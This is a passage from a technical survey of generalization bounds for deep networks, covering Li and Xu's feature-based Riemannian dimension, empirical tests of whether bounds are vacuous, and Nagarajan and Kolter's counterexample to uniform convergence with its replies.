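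The prior cannot depend on the training sample, for the reason given in Step 3. Removing the signs requires that swapping a training example with its ghost leave every function's complexity unchanged, and a prior built from the training sample changes under the swap. Ordinary chaining can use nets built from the sample because it produces one number for the whole class, the Rademacher complexity, which concentration then transfers to the gap, whereas a per-function bound has no single number to transfer. Li and Xu allow priors that depend on both the training and ghost samples, provided that swapping the two members of any pair leaves the prior unchanged, but the resulting bound involves the unseen ghost sample.

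The theorem recovers covering numbers in the worst case. Let N(ε) be the size of the smallest ε-net made of members of the class. If the prior is chosen to minimize the largest pointwise dimension in the class at scale ε, that minimum lies between log N(2ε) and log N(ε). The upper limit comes from a uniform prior on a smallest ε-net. Every ball of radius ε around a member of the class then contains a net function, so it has mass at least 1/N(ε). For the lower limit, a largest possible set of functions more than 2ε apart has at least N(2ε) members. Their balls of radius ε do not overlap, so under any prior at least one ball has mass at most 1/N(2ε). A prior for all scales at once can mix such nets with decreasing weights. The nets must come from a distance that does not depend on the sample, such as the largest difference on any example.

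Sorting functions into shells also narrows the difference between Dudley's integral and generic chaining. Suppose a bound for subsets adds up the largest complexity at each of k scales, with the supremum inside the sum. Sorting functions by all k complexities at once makes each complexity nearly constant within a cell, so applying the bound to each cell gives every function the sum of its own complexities. This requires a union bound over all the cells. With 8 scales and 33 shells per scale, the union bound adds 28 to log(1/δ), which raises √(log(1/δ)/n) by at most about 0.024 at n = 50,000.

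A per-function bound can also guide training. Suppose d(f) is a complexity for which L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ C√((d(f) + log(2/δ))/n) holds for every f, and let f̂ minimize the training loss plus this bound. Comparing f̂ with any fixed function f* and applying Hoeffding's inequality to f* gives

L(f̂) − L(f*) ≤ (C + √½)·√((d(f*) + log(2/δ))/n).

The right side contains the complexity of f*, not that of the worst function in the class. The result does not cover ordinary training, which minimizes the training loss without the penalty.

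### From weights to features

Applying the theorem to a network requires a lower bound on the prior mass near its trained weights. Li and Xu consider fully connected networks with weight matrices A₁, …, A_L, layer widths d₀, …, d_L, and 1-Lipschitz activations. Let H_l be the feature matrix of layer l, which contains the layer's outputs on the training sample with one column per example, and let H₀ contain the inputs.

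First they express the difference between two networks as an exact sum over layers. For two matrices, the identity is

A₂′A₁′ − A₂A₁ = A₂′(A₁′ − A₁) + (A₂′ − A₂)A₁.

The same decomposition works with activations between the layers. In the lth term of the sum, the layers below l have the trained weights, the layers above l have the other network's weights, and only layer l changes. The sum is exact however far apart the networks are, whereas a linear approximation around the trained weights is accurate only near them.

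Let M_l be the largest factor by which the layers above l can amplify a change in the output of layer l, for networks near the trained one. Each term is then at most M_l times the size of (A_l′ − A_l)H_{l−1}, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

|H_L′ − H_L|² ≤ L·Σ_l M_l²·|(A_l′ − A_l)H_{l−1}|².

The covers in the spectral bound also change the layers one at a time, but they use only the largest size of H_{l−1} that the norm limits allow. The bound here keeps the trained network's actual features. If these all lie on one line, only the effect of A_l on that line matters. For a layer of width 1,000, that effect is described by 1,000 numbers instead of a million.

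The right side of the inequality is a squared distance between weights that depends on the trained network. Changing a row of A_l increases this distance a lot in directions where the features have a lot of energy, and not at all in directions where they have none. The balls are therefore ellipsoids whose axes are determined by the eigenvalues of H_{l−1}H_{l−1}ᵀ. Because this distance is at least √n times the root mean square distance between outputs, its balls lie inside the corresponding balls for the output distance and give a valid upper bound on the pointwise dimension.

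### The effective dimension

Suppose for the moment that the ellipsoid's axes are known in advance. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of L·M_l²·H_{l−1}H_{l−1}ᵀ, and R a limit on the Frobenius norm of all the weights together. An ellipsoid of size √n·ε has half-axis ε√(n/λₖ) in direction k. If this is longer than about R, the ellipsoid spans the whole range of allowed weights, and the direction costs nothing. Otherwise the prior mass shrinks in proportion to the half-axis divided by R. Li and Xu define the effective rank r as the number of eigenvalues with λₖR² ≥ nε²/2, and the effective dimension as

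d_eff = ½ Σₖ≤ᵣ log(8R²λₖ/(nε²)).

Take the five-layer network of width 1,000 again, with every spectral norm equal to 2, inputs of length 1 and, in addition, R = 10. The features entering layer l have length at most 2^(l−1), and the layers above it can amplify changes by at most 2^(5−l). At these limits, the eigenvalues at every layer add up to 5·2⁸·n = 1,280n. If the features have rank 10 and equal energy in each direction, every nonzero λₖ is 128n. At ε = 0.1,

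d_eff = ½ · 10 · log(8 · 100 · 128/0.01) = 5 · 16.1 = 81.

If the same energy is spread over all 1,000 directions, d_eff is about 5,770. If the eigenvalues instead fall by a factor of e from each direction to the next, only 17 of them exceed the threshold and d_eff is 85, although the matrix has full rank.

The amplification factors M_l appear only inside the logarithm. Making all of them 10 times larger raises d_eff from 81 to 104 in the rank-10 case and from 85 to 133 in the exponential-decay case. The product of spectral norms is a valid but crude choice for M_l, and software for verifying networks can compute smaller values.

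To compare their bound with norm bounds, Li and Xu replace each log x in it with the larger x and show that the resulting bound grows with products of spectral norms. In the rank-10 example, this replaces 16.1 with about 10 million for each direction.

### A prior over subspaces

The axes of the ellipsoid depend on the trained features, so they are not known in advance. A prior concentrated on the directions the trained network uses would depend on the data.

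Li and Xu solve this with a prior in stages. For each layer, draw a rank r, then a random r-dimensional subspace of the layer's d_{l−1}-dimensional input space, then each row of the weight matrix uniformly from a ball in that subspace. They show that the subspace need not match the top eigenspace of the trained features exactly. A mismatch matters only in proportion to the energy of the features in the directions it affects, so a subspace can be quite wrong about weak directions and still be close enough. The pointwise dimension then has two main parts:

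- Given a good subspace, each of the d_l rows must land in its ellipsoid, which costs d_l·d_eff.
- The random subspace must be close enough to the right one. Li and Xu's estimate for this extends known covering numbers for sets of subspaces to ellipsoidal distances, and the cost is of order d_{l−1}·d_eff.

Drawing the rank adds only log d_{l−1}. The total for the network is, up to constants and such logarithms,

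D(f, ε) = Σ_l (d_l + d_{l−1})·d_eff(l),

which Li and Xu call the Riemannian dimension. The form is natural, since a matrix of rank r with d_l rows and d_{l−1} columns has r(d_l + d_{l−1} − r) free parameters. But the weights themselves need not have low rank, as they must in the covers of Ledent and colleagues. Only the features have to be compressed.

The method depends on all the units in a layer receiving the same features, so that the same subspace can be used for every row. In the rank-10 example, specifying a 10-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space takes 10·990 = 9,900 parameters. For a general model with a million weights and 10,000 active directions, specifying the subspace would take about 10 billion parameters, far more than the number of weights.

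Treating D as roughly constant over the relevant scales gives the rate

L(f) − L̂(f) ≲ √((1/n) Σ_l (d_l + d_{l−1})·d_eff(l)).

If the inputs and all the hidden features of the five-layer network have rank 10, the sum is about 810,000. With 50,000 examples the rate is 4.0, which is vacuous but still much smaller than the rate of about 29 from counting weights at the same scale and the 110 from the spectral bound. All three values omit constant factors.

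### Features on the sample and features on new data

The distance in the multiscale theorem depends on both the sample and the population, so the bound also depends on the trained network's features on new inputs. Li and Xu therefore prove two theorems for networks.

The unconditional theorem replaces H_lH_lᵀ with

H_lH_lᵀ + n·E[h_l(x)h_l(x)ᵀ],

where h_l(x) is the output of layer l on a fresh input x. For a loss that is K-Lipschitz in the network's outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network whose weights have Frobenius norm at most R satisfies

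L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ C·(K·inf over a of [a + (1/√n) ∫ₐ^(1/K) √D(f, cε) dε] + √(log(2 log(2n)/δ)/n)),

with absolute constants c and C. The factors M_l must now be valid for new inputs as well as for the sample. The theorem makes no assumption that the features are compressed. If they are not, D is large and so is the bound. But nobody can evaluate it from the training sample, because the second term in the matrix is an average over the unknown distribution.

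Dropping that term would be wrong because training has adapted the weights to the sample. The features could have low rank on the training examples but spread over many directions on new ones. Weight changes in those extra directions would change the outputs on new data but not on the training examples, so a dimension computed from the sample would not count those directions.

The second theorem uses only the features on the training sample, under a condition that rules this out. Call a direction active at scale ε if its eigenvalue of H_lH_lᵀ is at least

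θ = nε²/(2L·M²_{l+1}·R²),

which is the threshold in the effective rank. (R can be replaced here by a constant times the trained network's own norm, except when that norm is extremely small.) The condition has two parts:

- Within the active directions, the population energy of the features is at most κ times their energy on the sample.
- In any direction orthogonal to the active ones, the population energy is at most b·θ.

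Both must hold simultaneously for every layer, every network in the class and every scale. The constants κ and b then affect the bound mostly through logarithms. Li and Xu used this version in their experiments, in which the dimension fell as networks grew.

Nobody has verified the condition for trained networks. For a single network fixed in advance, it would be a routine statement about estimating a second-moment matrix from n examples. But the condition must hold for every network in the class, so it is itself a uniform convergence statement, about features instead of losses. Li and Xu pose as an open problem whether it follows from milder assumptions on the tails of the features, and they outline a possible approach based on a two-layer special case.

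They also suggest splitting the sample, with one part for training and the other for checking the features. This would avoid the uniform requirement, because the network doesn't depend on the second part. But Hoeffding's inequality already bounds the test loss to within 0.014 with 10,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence. Splitting the sample would therefore help explain a network's gap in terms of its features, but it would not give a tighter guarantee.

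## Checking whether the bound says anything

A bound evaluated on a trained network can be too large to guarantee anything, or it can move in the wrong direction when the measured gap changes. For example, a bound equal to a million times the true gap would rank networks perfectly, even though it would guarantee nothing. If a bound were 0.3 for every network, it would be a real guarantee but could not explain why one network generalizes better than another.

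For the first test, requiring a value below 1 is lenient. Random guessing is wrong half the time with two equally common classes and 90% of the time with ten, so a bound on the test error is informative only below 0.5 or 0.9, respectively. For the second test, researchers have varied the labels, the network's width and depth, and the number of training examples, and compared how the bound and the generalization gap change.

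### True labels and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet by stochastic gradient descent, without weight decay or normalization and with the same settings on every dataset. Because the architecture never changed, a bound that depends only on the number of weights would give the same value for true and random labels. During training on CIFAR-10, the generalization gap and the product of the spectral norms rose together for both kinds of labels, but the Euclidean norm of the weights did not track the gap.

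The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but the margins were growing too, and dividing the product by the margins removed the drift. Margins divided by the full spectral complexity also ordered the datasets plausibly. These normalized margins were much larger for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, than for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, which sorts the same kind of images into 100 classes, they were about as small as for CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the test error on CIFAR-100 was also large. Weight decay did not visibly change the normalized margins, which is consistent with its minor effect on test error.

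This experiment tests only the trend, because the plot rescales the curves so that the two for random labels meet, and the normalized margins omit constants and logarithms. Success with labels also doesn't carry over to other changes. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) notes that norm-based bounds are generally vacuous and sometimes correlate negatively with generalization.

### Width and depth

Ledent and colleagues trained fully connected networks of increasing width on MNIST, placing four linear layers before each nonlinear one to encourage low rank. Accuracy and the generalization gap stayed constant as width increased, so an ideal bound would have stayed constant too. Their rank-based bound grew with width, though much more slowly than the competing bounds.

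The Riemannian dimension of Li and Xu, which measures how many directions each layer's features occupy, falls as networks grow. On MNIST they trained networks with nine hidden layers. The first two had width 2,048, and the other seven shared a width that varied across networks from 64 to 4,096. On CIFAR-10 they trained residual networks with 20 to 110 layers. The table shows some of their results, where the VC figure is (number of weights) × (depth) × (log of the number of weights). The last column is the square root of d/n, where d is the dimension and n is the number of training examples (60,000 for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10).

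| Network | Measured gap | Weights | VC figure | Riemannian dimension d | √(d/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 0.0205 | 6.0 million | 9.3 × 10⁸ | 64 million | 33 |
| MNIST, width 512 | 0.0186 | 8.4 million | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 53 million | 30 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 0.0210 | 115 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 48 million | 28 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0752 | 0.27 million | 6.7 × 10⁷ | 8.8 million | 13 |
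| ResNet-56 | 0.0637 | 0.85 million | 6.5 × 10⁸ | 5.2 million | 10 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.0576 | 1.7 million | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 2.6 million | 7.2 |

Every value in the last column is vacuous, even before multiplying by the unknown constant. The spectral bound on the MNIST networks is far worse, between 2 × 10¹⁵ and 1.5 × 10¹⁶.

The residual networks pass the second test. Their generalization gap and dimension both shrink with depth, while the number of weights and the VC figure rise. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between dimension and gap is 0.89. The MNIST networks can't be used for this test because their gap varies between 0.016 and 0.022 with no trend. Their dimension falls steadily with width, and its rank correlation with the gap is −0.07.

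According to the appendix, Li and Xu computed the one-scale version of their bound with features from the training sample only, so the values rest on the unverified condition about features on new data. They replaced the amplification factors of the upper layers with products of spectral norms, which is valid only if the product is large enough for every nearby network too. They acknowledge that the product at the trained weights doesn't establish this. They chose the scale ε by numerical search. The theorem limits ε to the range where a change in the outputs could still matter to a bounded loss, but the upper end of the search grows with the spectral norms and can lie far above that limit. The tables do not list the scales chosen.

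For the residual networks they treated every convolution as a dense matrix. A dense layer between two feature maps of 16,384 numbers has 268 million weights, so the 0.27 million listed for ResNet-20 must be the count for the convolutional network. The dimension is larger than the number of weights in every row of their tables except the widest MNIST network. (The comparison slightly favours counting weights, since a bound of that kind also multiplies the count by a logarithm.)

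To save memory, they also used a random projection to compress each feature matrix of a residual network to one eighth of its dimension, or to 8,192 if that is smaller. The compressed matrix cannot have a rank above one eighth of the original dimension, and every layer they list for ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 has exactly that rank, for example 2,048 out of 16,384. The true ranks could be higher, so the dimensions of the shallower networks may be underestimates. Correcting any underestimates would make the dimensions fall more steeply with depth and make the bounds larger.

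Their tables also help explain why the dimension falls on MNIST. Each layer's contribution is its effective rank times the sum of its input and output widths times a logarithmic factor. Without the logarithmic factors, the contributions add up to 14.8 million at width 64 and 17.7 million at width 4,096. The later layers have tiny ranks, 12 out of 4,096 in some cases, but the first three weight matrices make up 94% of the sum in the widest network. The dimension still falls by a quarter, but only because the average logarithmic factor drops from 4.4 to 2.7. That factor depends on the chosen scale and the size of the weights as well as the features.

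### How many examples would be enough

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani, in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (2022), measure how far a vacuous bound is from being useful. They keep the trained network, copy its training set until the training loss plus the bound falls to 1, and report the size of the enlarged set. For MNIST networks with a few hidden layers, this size ranges from 10¹² to 10³³ examples across the widths and depths they plot. The spectral bound required more examples than the parameter-counting bounds, even for networks with millions of weights.

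Their own cover, for networks that add a little Gaussian noise to each layer's output, did best. With noise, slightly different inputs to a layer produce almost the same output distribution, and no later layer can make two distributions easier to tell apart. Errors therefore add up over the layers instead of growing by each layer's Lipschitz constant, and the cover's size does not depend on the norms of the weights. The number of examples needed depends only logarithmically on the noise level, so noise with standard deviation 10⁻²⁴⁰ was enough to improve on the other bounds. Even so, the bound would need on the order of a million times as many examples as MNIST has to be nonvacuous. The proof also requires bounded activations, which excludes ReLU.

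### Bounds below 1

Most bounds that pass the first test for large networks come from PAC-Bayesian theory. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, draw the weights at random from a distribution that they choose by minimizing the bound. The resulting bounds were below 1 for networks with millions of weights and far fewer training examples. They note that a first layer of 72 units on MNIST is enough to make a VC bound vacuous. Such a layer has 56,448 weights, nearly as many as there are training images. Biggs and Guedj (2022), in *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks*, obtained non-vacuous bounds without random weights for networks with one hidden layer, smooth activations and normalized inputs. They trained these networks by ordinary gradient descent on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set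 of clothing images.

A bound can pass the first test without explaining generalization. The tightest PAC-Bayesian bounds usually come from training a prior on one part of the data and using the rest for the bound. *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) compares such bounds with the simplest alternative, training on the first part and using the second as a test set. The test-set guarantee was better in 13 of the 14 cases.

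They also prove that, for most PAC-Bayesian bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on the distribution of training loss over predictors drawn from the prior. To guarantee an error of 1.5% with 60,000 examples and 96.5% confidence, a standard bound by Olivier Catoni needs a prior that puts a mass of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² on predictors with training error below 1.65%. The negative logarithm of this mass is about 26, and √(26/(2n)) is about 0.015 for n = 60,000.

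An uninformed prior cannot supply even that small mass. Random guesses on MNIST would get below 1.65% error with probability less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. If the prior already sorts the images into ten groups that each contain a single digit, and only the group labels are assigned at random, the labels are all correct with probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough. With 20 such groups, each labelled at random, the probability is 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰, which is far too small. Picard-Weibel and colleagues do point to a 2022 result that gets tight bounds without data splitting, using a prior that favours networks that compress well. They credit its success more to compression than to PAC-Bayes.

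Lei and Xie report values below 1 for their norm-based bound on ReLU networks with one hidden layer of up to 262,144 units. They trained the networks to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart on 13,007 images, and airplanes from cars on 10,000, stopping once the training error fell below 10% or after 20 or 50 epochs. These problems are easy, and because they have only two classes, the bound must be below 0.5 to be informative. With inputs of length 1 and 13,007 examples, the main term can reach about 0.27 times the path norm measured from initialization, so a useful guarantee requires the weights to stay close enough to their initial values to keep that norm in the low single digits.

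Researchers disagree about what counts as non-vacuous for larger networks. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report non-vacuous bounds for unmodified networks with up to 600 million weights trained on ImageNet. *Bound to Disagree* calls these guarantees, which depend on a partition of the input space, vacuous.

### Norms that grow with the sample

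More data normally reduces the generalization gap, so a bound on the gap should fall as the number of training examples n grows. Norm bounds have √n in the denominator, but the norms in the numerator belong to the trained network and can change with n. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like n^(−0.43). The distance of the weights from initialization grew at least like n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew like n. As a result, the spectral bound and a related PAC-Bayesian bound grew at least like n^0.68. At these rates, doubling the data cuts the test error by about a quarter and raises the bounds by at least about 60%.

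Choosing a larger margin did not remove the growth. Measuring distance from a better centre than the initial weights would not remove it either, because the distance between the weights learned from two independent samples grew in the same way. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. These findings weaken the sample-size measure of Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani, which copies the training set and keeps the weights fixed. If the norms grow with new data, the number of examples needed may be larger than this measure gives, or no number may be enough.

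Some bounds avoid this problem. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) tested an optimization-based bound on two modern residual networks, with 500 to 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images per class. The bound fell as the generalization gap fell, and was close to the gap on the full training set.

### A classifier that defeats every uniform bound

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a smaller class could repair such bounds. They considered the smallest class that could work, which contains only the functions that the training algorithm outputs after excluding a set of samples with probability δ. They constructed a problem in which even this class has a vacuous uniform bound, although every function in it has a tiny test error.

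Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part has a few coordinates and equals 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part has D independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 32/D, so its squared length is close to 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step on the n training examples. Its weights are then 2nu on the signal and Σᵢ yᵢ·(noise of example i) on the noise.

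Take D = 1,024n and look at the score, counted as positive when it agrees with the label.

- On a new example, the signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4. The noise contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(n/D) = 1. The classifier is wrong only if this amount falls below −4, which has probability 0.003%.
- On a training example, the weights contain that example's own noise, which adds about 32. The score is about 36, so the training error is zero.
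- On a training example whose noise has its sign reversed, the score is about 4 − 32 = −28. The classifier is wrong on every such example.

Reversing the noise in the whole training sample S gives a sample S′ that is exactly as likely as S, since Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform bound may fail on a set of samples with total probability δ, but that set must be the same for every function in the class. So for most samples S, the class contains the classifier trained on S, and the bound must hold for that classifier on S′. The classifier has loss 1 on S′ and test loss near 0, so the bound must be close to 1.

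The usual norm bound fails here however large the sample size n is. The weights have length about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margins are about 36. Twice the Rademacher complexity bound, divided by the margin, is therefore 2 · 5.7 · 6√n/(36√n) = 1.9 for every n.

On S′ the training loss exceeds the test loss, which is the harmless direction. A bound on L(f) − L̂(f) alone could in principle remain small, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that their theorem does not cover such one-sided bounds. This exemption doesn't help chaining, because symmetrization works the same way in both directions and 2E R̂ also bounds the expected largest value of L̂(f) − L(f). For nearly every sample S, the class contains the classifier trained on S′, which is wrong on all of S. So 2E R̂ is at least about 1 − δ, and no choice of nets or partitions can give an upper bound below that. Nagarajan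 and Kolter show that PAC-Bayesian bounds, which are usually one-sided in form, are also nearly vacuous here.

To check that the effect is not limited to linear classifiers, they trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell like 1/√n as the training set size n grew from 4,096 to 65,536. They then moved every training point radially onto the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The moved points are also a random sample from the same distribution, but the network misclassified them all. Each moved point is 0.1 from a training point with the opposite label, whereas two random points on these spheres are about 1.4 apart or more. The network's boundary bends around the training points in regions that new points almost never reach.

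They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple at a large scale and irregular at a small one. The theorem does not prove this, and it leaves open whether uniform bounds can work when training uses explicit regularization such as weight decay, which Li and Xu used in their experiments. Uniform convergence is known to be necessary for learning in classification, but *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that this result concerns whether a class is learnable under every distribution, and does not imply that uniform convergence can explain the success of one algorithm on one distribution.

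### Replies to the objection

Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy replied in 2020 by applying uniform convergence to a different function. They pair the trained classifier f̂ with a simpler surrogate f₀ and write

L(f̂) = L(f₀) + [L(f̂) − L(f₀)].

In a simplified version of the example, f₀ is the trained classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It belongs to a class with only a few parameters, so a uniform bound controls its test loss. The calculation above gives 0.003% for the bracket. Under this reply, f̂ itself still lies in no class that is fixed in advance and has a small two-sided uniform bound. Bounding the bracket requires a separate argument about the algorithm and the distribution, which is the hard part for a trained deep network.

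Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2020 to compare only functions that fit the actual sample perfectly. In the example, this excludes the classifier trained on S′ whenever the sample is S, which removes the damaging pairs. Frederic Koehler joined them in 2021 to prove such a result for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. In its simplest form, every weight vector of length at most b that fits the sample exactly has a test loss of at most about b²·E|x|²/n. In the settings where the shortest such vector is known to generalize well, this bound approaches the noise variance, which is the loss of the best possible predictor. An extra factor of 2 would put the bound above that loss by the full noise variance. Their general theorem replaces b²·E|x|² with the square of an expected supremum of a Gaussian process. Because γ₂ determines that supremum only up to a constant,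 generic chaining would lose the precision the result needs. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro agree with Nagarajan and Kolter that bounding the difference between training and test loss cannot explain good generalization in their own regression problem, even for a class tailored to the algorithm and the distribution.

A third reply, which Nagarajan and Kolter anticipated, is to give each function its own bound. If the bound depends only on the function, its value for the classifier trained on S must also hold on S′, so it is close to 1 for most S. But the multiscale bound of Li and Xu can differ between samples for the same function, because it measures distance partly on the sample. For example, a prior can set the noise weights to zero and pick a long signal weight vector in a random direction. About half of the classifiers drawn from it label every example correctly with a large margin. With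 a ramp loss of margin 1, the classifier trained on S agrees with them on all of S and on 99.9% of new data, so it is within 0.04 of them. Its pointwise dimension at that scale is about log 2, and for n = 50,000 the complexity term is about 0.045, not counting the unknown constant. On S′ the same classifier is at distance 1 from them, and its complexity is large, as the theorem of Nagarajan and Kolter requires.

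The other part of that distance is measured on new data. Evaluating it requires already knowing that the trained classifier agrees with a simple one on nearly all new inputs, which is almost the same as knowing the trained classifier's test loss. Li and Xu's formula for networks uses feature matrices instead, but it does not give the small value. The noise gives the training inputs about n active directions, and the formula multiplies this number by the input width D. For n = 50,000, the result is above 15,000.
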